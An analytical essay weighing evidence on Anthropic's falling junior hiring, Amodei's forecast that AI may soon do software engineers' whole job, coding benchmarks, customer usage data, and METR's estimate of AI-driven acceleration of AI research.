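On 23 October 2026, the *Guardian* published outside researchers' objections to the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic had written it from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares". The newspaper expected Anthropic to list on the stock market as early as November. By 28 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing Anthropic as a "$1 trillion public company".

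Posada's suspicion is reasonable. Investors would like to hear that agents help each employee produce more. They might even welcome the fall in junior hiring, because a company that can save on staff by using Claude is a possible customer. So publishing a result that is unwelcome to graduates does not by itself show that Anthropic was acting against its own interest.

Posada also pointed out that no independent auditors had assessed the study. An audit would be especially useful for checking the definition of a junior. If Anthropic had changed its job levels as it grew, someone it would have hired as a junior in early 2025 might now count as mid-level. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outsider with access to the personnel records could rule it out.

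Besides warning about the output figures, the researchers listed what Anthropic does for its employees, including stock ownership, an early warning system for jobs at risk, and transfers to other roles, and conceded that none of it directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with," they wrote. These caveats make the study more credible, but they don't replace a check by someone with no stake in the company.

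Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to give some software development to AI while hiring fewer entry-level workers. Baker is criticizing Anthropic's choices rather than its figures, and the concern is close to Hochstein's worry about future senior engineers. Baker also found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck". Hochstein similarly points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If much of the agents' output isn't worth reading, the lack of human attention may do little harm.

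The *Guardian* also said that Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs had not come true. He gave that warning in May 2025 and, according to Dominguez, allowed up to five years, so it's too early to call the warning wrong.

### Other reasons to hire fewer juniors

Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the *Guardian* that job markets exposed to AI had been getting worse before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He was talking about the wider economy, not Anthropic. He suggested that some recent job losses were cuts to staff hired during the pandemic, and that some employers were blaming AI for layoffs they might have made anyway.

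Pandemic hiring can't directly explain what happened at Anthropic, which was small at the time and has grown quickly since. But layoffs elsewhere may have made it easier to recruit experienced engineers. Anthropic has also become much richer and better known since early 2025, so it can attract people who might once have turned it down. A company that triples in size in a year may not have enough experienced staff with time to train beginners, whether or not they use AI. Promotions would also lower the junior share of existing staff, though not of new hires.

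The share of juniors in nontechnical jobs held steady, which counts against some of these explanations. If Anthropic had become too busy to train beginners, it would probably have hired fewer of them in sales and finance too. But a sudden supply of experienced engineers would affect only technical hiring, so it could still explain part of the fall.

Other evidence points more specifically to AI. Tencent Technology reports that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Those roles may always have needed more experience, so the comparison is only suggestive. The timing is more persuasive, because the sharpest fall in junior postings followed a big improvement in Claude. Managers also cited AI as a reason for hiring less. But the junior share had been falling since early 2025, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so the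 early decline may have had another cause.

Dominguez cites several studies that found similar patterns elsewhere. An August 2026 update from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap came more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger followed 62 million US workers and found that junior employment at companies that adopted AI began to fall behind in early 2023.

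That was two years before Claude Code, when models could write short pieces of code but couldn't do much of a junior engineer's job alone. Companies that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways, such as more software staff or earlier overhiring. The findings show that Anthropic isn't unusual in hiring fewer juniors, but they don't establish how much of the decline AI caused.

In July 2026, Fortune reported that McCrory, who co-wrote the October study, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market as a whole. Unemployment had been 4.2% in June. The national rate can easily stay about the same when hiring of junior programmers falls, because they are a tiny part of the workforce and some who can't get a programming job will find other work.

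For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), McCrory, Wilmers and Massenkoff interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, a pattern similar to Anthropic's. The sample did not include companies that had tried Claude and given it up, so the interviews are a better guide to how committed users are changing than to employers in general.

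## Does it follow that AI can do a software engineer's whole job?

It doesn't follow, because an engineer who no longer writes code may still choose the problem, design the solution, check the result and take responsibility for it. Claude took over much of that work during 2026, but in early December people at Anthropic were still doing some of it, and the best models were still failing many realistic coding tasks.

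At Davos, Amodei went straight from describing engineers who had stopped writing code to saying that a model "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of the job end to end. That period runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, so about six weeks of it remained in early December. A forecast of what "might" happen can't strictly be proved wrong, so it is more useful to ask whether what he described has happened.

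### What a model would have to do

"End to end" is a harder condition to meet than "most". Suppose the online shop's engineer gets ten requests in a week. If Claude does 90% of the work on each, the engineer still has ten changes to finish. If Claude instead takes nine requests from complaint to release and can't do the tenth, the engineer has only one left to do. Claude does about 90% of the work in both cases, but it does most of the job end to end only in the second. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged lines is consistent with either case.

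The whole job starts with deciding that the email complaint matters more than, say, a slow checkout page. The engineer is also responsible for the result, and if customers can't log in the next day, someone has to explain why and fix the problem. Claude could write the explanation, but the shop's owner can't hold Claude responsible the way they can an employee.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei spoke of a time when the model "is doing" this work. That sounds like a forecast of what models will actually do, which is harder to meet than a forecast of what they could do if companies allowed it.

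### How fast models have improved

The best argument for Amodei's inference is how quickly models have moved from small coding tasks to large ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks.

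The last of those steps is an eightfold increase in a year, or a doubling every four months. At that rate, twelve hours in March 2026 would become about 57 hours by December, or roughly seven working days. METR had trouble measuring even the spring's models because it had too few tasks that were long enough. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned in November that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

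A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to notice when it fails. Anthropic says the trend looks the same for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, but even 80% isn't enough for long projects. If a project has ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody corrects mistakes, all ten will succeed only about 11% of the time. Agents can find and fix some of their own mistakes, so the real odds are better, but they depend on how good the checks are.

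Anthropic also argues that judgment may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. Its test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher is an early sign of this. The argument is a good reason not to assume that people will always be better at design or choosing problems. But it doesn't show when models will catch up, and Amodei predicted that they would within a year.

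### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis, who was on stage for the forecast, was more cautious. The year before, he had given a 50% chance that a system would have all the cognitive abilities of a person by the end of the decade, and he said his timeline was still about the same. He agreed that progress had been remarkable, but he thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than other work, partly because their output can be verified. A chemist may have to make and test a compound to check a prediction, which takes much longer than running a program.

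He also thought models were missing some abilities. He said that coming up with a question or a theory was "much much harder" than solving an existing problem, and might need one or two further breakthroughs.

Quick, reliable checks help a model both in training, when developers can reward it for code that passes tests, and at work, when it can run the tests itself and try again if they fail. Anthropic's results are most impressive where such checks exist. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how much the original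 code can be improved.

The newest models have done something similar in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

Hassabis was contrasting code with natural science, but parts of an engineer's job are also harder to check than code. A test can show in seconds that the sign-up page accepts an email address with a space after it, but not that the shop was right to fix this before the slow checkout page. His point supports what Amodei said about code but weakens the inference from code to the whole job. If models learned to code quickly because code is easy to check, their progress in coding is a poor guide to how soon they will learn the rest of the job.

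Companies can also check some of their other decisions. The shop could show half its customers a sign-up page with a box for a phone number and the other half a page without one, then count how many in each group sign up. But this might take weeks, while Claude can run a set of tests many times in an afternoon.

### Would better models be enough?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further than Hassabis in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses the middle layer. They argue that more capable models alone won't automate the outer layers, deciding and delivering.

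This is convincing for the part of the job that involves answering for the result. If the shop's payment system charges customers twice, the owner will want a person to take responsibility, however good the model is. It is less convincing for design, because a model with enough information about the shop and its customers might make better design decisions than the engineer, and the owner would then have little reason to overrule it.

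Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mainly about jobs. They reject the idea that companies will lay off engineers en masse once AI reaches some level of ability. Their example of "AI washing" is the financial technology company Block, which announced 4,000 layoffs in February and credited AI with making smaller teams possible. But Amodei's forecast could come true without layoffs. A company might let Claude do nearly everything and keep its engineers to start more projects and take responsibility for them.

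Cherny has made a prediction closer to the one they reject. In February, Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Cherny thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year. In December, Anthropic was still hiring engineers. The title isn't a very good test, though, because a job's title can change without the work changing, and vice versa.

### Where things stood in December 2026

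Lesse said in her October talk that her platform team already let Anthropic's agents repair tests without a person, but 杨 reports that the company was still considering how to let them change the main codebase unaided. Lesse said engineering managers remained very cautious about this, although the limits on what agents could do alone were shifting.

This seems to conflict with the Claude Code team's practice of merging its lowest-risk changes without human approval. The two probably differ because a person on that team has usually asked for the change, while Lesse was talking about agents that act without anyone's involvement. Her team also runs services that the rest of the company depends on, so a mistake there could do more damage.

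The agents may already be good enough for much of the work that managers won't give them, even if nobody is willing to test them on a live service. But if the forecast is about what models actually do, that work doesn't count towards it until managers hand it over.

A more direct measure of ability is FrontierCode 2.0, a test of AI models by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the first version, launched in June, mainly tested whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's change. More than 20 developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

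The second version is harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says the model solutions now change 89% more lines on average, and the instructions leave more for the AI to work out. For example, a request might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another. At the shop, a thorough agent asked to fix the sign-up page would notice that the login page also rejects addresses with a space.

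Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 had led with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The 49.1% is an average of marks, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and one that meets them all gets marks for its overall quality.

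If every task counts equally, the share of acceptable solutions must therefore be at least as high as the score. About 61% of Fable's solutions were acceptable if those solutions earned 80% of the marks on average, and about 55% were acceptable if they earned 90%.

A good engineer probably wouldn't score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the real project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding rare cases that the original change had missed. Even so, a model that fails an essential requirement in perhaps four tasks out of ten needs someone to check its work. Cognition considers software engineering by agents "far from solved", and says models still struggle to work out what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of a change. The test also leaves out the first part of the job, choosing which problem to solve.

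Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, provided evidence against "maybe all" in July, the week the forecast period began. He found no job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, for which Claude handled every task (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). McCrory said complex work still depended on people to direct AI systems and catch their errors. His finding doesn't rule out "most", and Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

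Amodei has kept talking about the subject but doesn't appear to have said whether this forecast has come true. In May he discussed what happens if AI automates 90% of a job and people do the rest, which is closer to "most" than to "all". In June, according to Lichtenberg, he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In July the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported his warning that coding would disappear first and software engineering after it. That order implies that the two differ, a distinction he passed over quickly at Davos.

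By early December, the "all" in Amodei's prediction had not come true, even at Anthropic. Claude was doing most of the coding there, and probably most of the testing and debugging too. It is harder to say whether Claude was doing most of the job end to end, because Anthropic hasn't published the share of changes that Claude takes from request to release without help.

### Engineers at other companies

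Amodei's forecast was about software engineers in general, so it matters whether Anthropic's are typical. Anthropic's engineers aren't the only ones who say they have stopped writing code. Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher, known on X as Roon, who wrote in January, "100%, I don't write code anymore." But Roon, like Anthropic's engineers, works for a company that sells coding models.

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring other software, is a better comparison because it buys coding agents instead of making them, so it has less reason to exaggerate. A speaker on the company's podcast said he didn't think any of the company's engineers were writing code anymore. But his evidence was that all of the engineering teams used tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and an engineer can use such a tool every day and still write some code by hand.

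Anthropic's share of more than 80% isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 30%, because the figures are 13 months apart. Claude Code was two months old when Microsoft's chief executive gave his estimate. A fair comparison would need figures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for the same month as Anthropic's, all counting merged lines.

Cherny predicted in January that most of the industry would see numbers like his "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. He may be right about the share of code, but he has also said that coding isn't solved for customers with very large and complicated codebases. Engineers elsewhere will probably experience what Anthropic's have, but Anthropic's example is little help in predicting how soon.

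### How Anthropic's customers use Claude

A broader Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In a typical session, the person sent about four messages, and each led to around ten actions by Claude.

In a session with ten planning decisions and ten execution decisions, Claude would on average make three of the first and eight of the second, or 11 of the 20. By that count, Claude was making most of the decisions even though people still decided most of what to build, so "most" is a weak test on its own.

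Customers also gave Claude more of the work that surrounds code, which is consistent with the forecast. In seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent running software, such as releasing or monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%.

But the results still depended on the user. Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood the task, and counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that it had worked.

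| | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per message | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Sessions that were verified successes | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified successes when something went wrong | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Sessions abandoned when something went wrong | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

If Claude could do the whole job, it shouldn't matter so much who was giving the instructions. The success rates are for sessions with the same kind of work, of similar value and in the same month, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. Some of it may come from how the model rated users' expertise, because a person can look more expert in a session that goes well.

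Being a programmer mattered much less than understanding the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows which rules a program must follow can apparently get Claude to write it almost as reliably as an engineer. This supports Amodei's view that models can take over the coding, but it suggests that somebody still has to understand the problem.

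The study understates how independently Claude works now. It ended in April 2026, three months before the forecast period began, and it left out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use.

### How far the self-improvement loop has closed

Amodei brought up the engineers at Davos because he thought models that write code would help build their successors sooner. Two weeks later, Krieger said more boldly that "Claude is now writing Claude," according to ITPro, but he was talking about the code for Anthropic's products. Building a new model also takes research ideas, experiments, chips and months of training.

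In June, Anthropic defined a closed loop as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote, "We are not there yet." It said Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a clearly specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing goals. It thought that in the most likely next stage, AI would do much of the development while people set the direction and judged the results.

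The loop can speed up long before it closes, and there is now outside evidence that it has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

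If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, the kind Hassabis considered easiest to automate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, though METR has less reason than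 Anthropic to exaggerate.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI "twice as quickly as last year". This is a little too broad, because METR measured how fast the models improved on tests, and that rate can double even if the company doesn't release models twice as often or get twice as much work done.

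METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

At Davos, Amodei named chips and training time as parts of the loop that AI couldn't speed up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that if the trend continues, AI could be fully capable of improving itself in less than a year. He calls this a "naive extrapolation", and it depends heavily on the size of the recent acceleration, which is very small if the true figure is close to 1.1.
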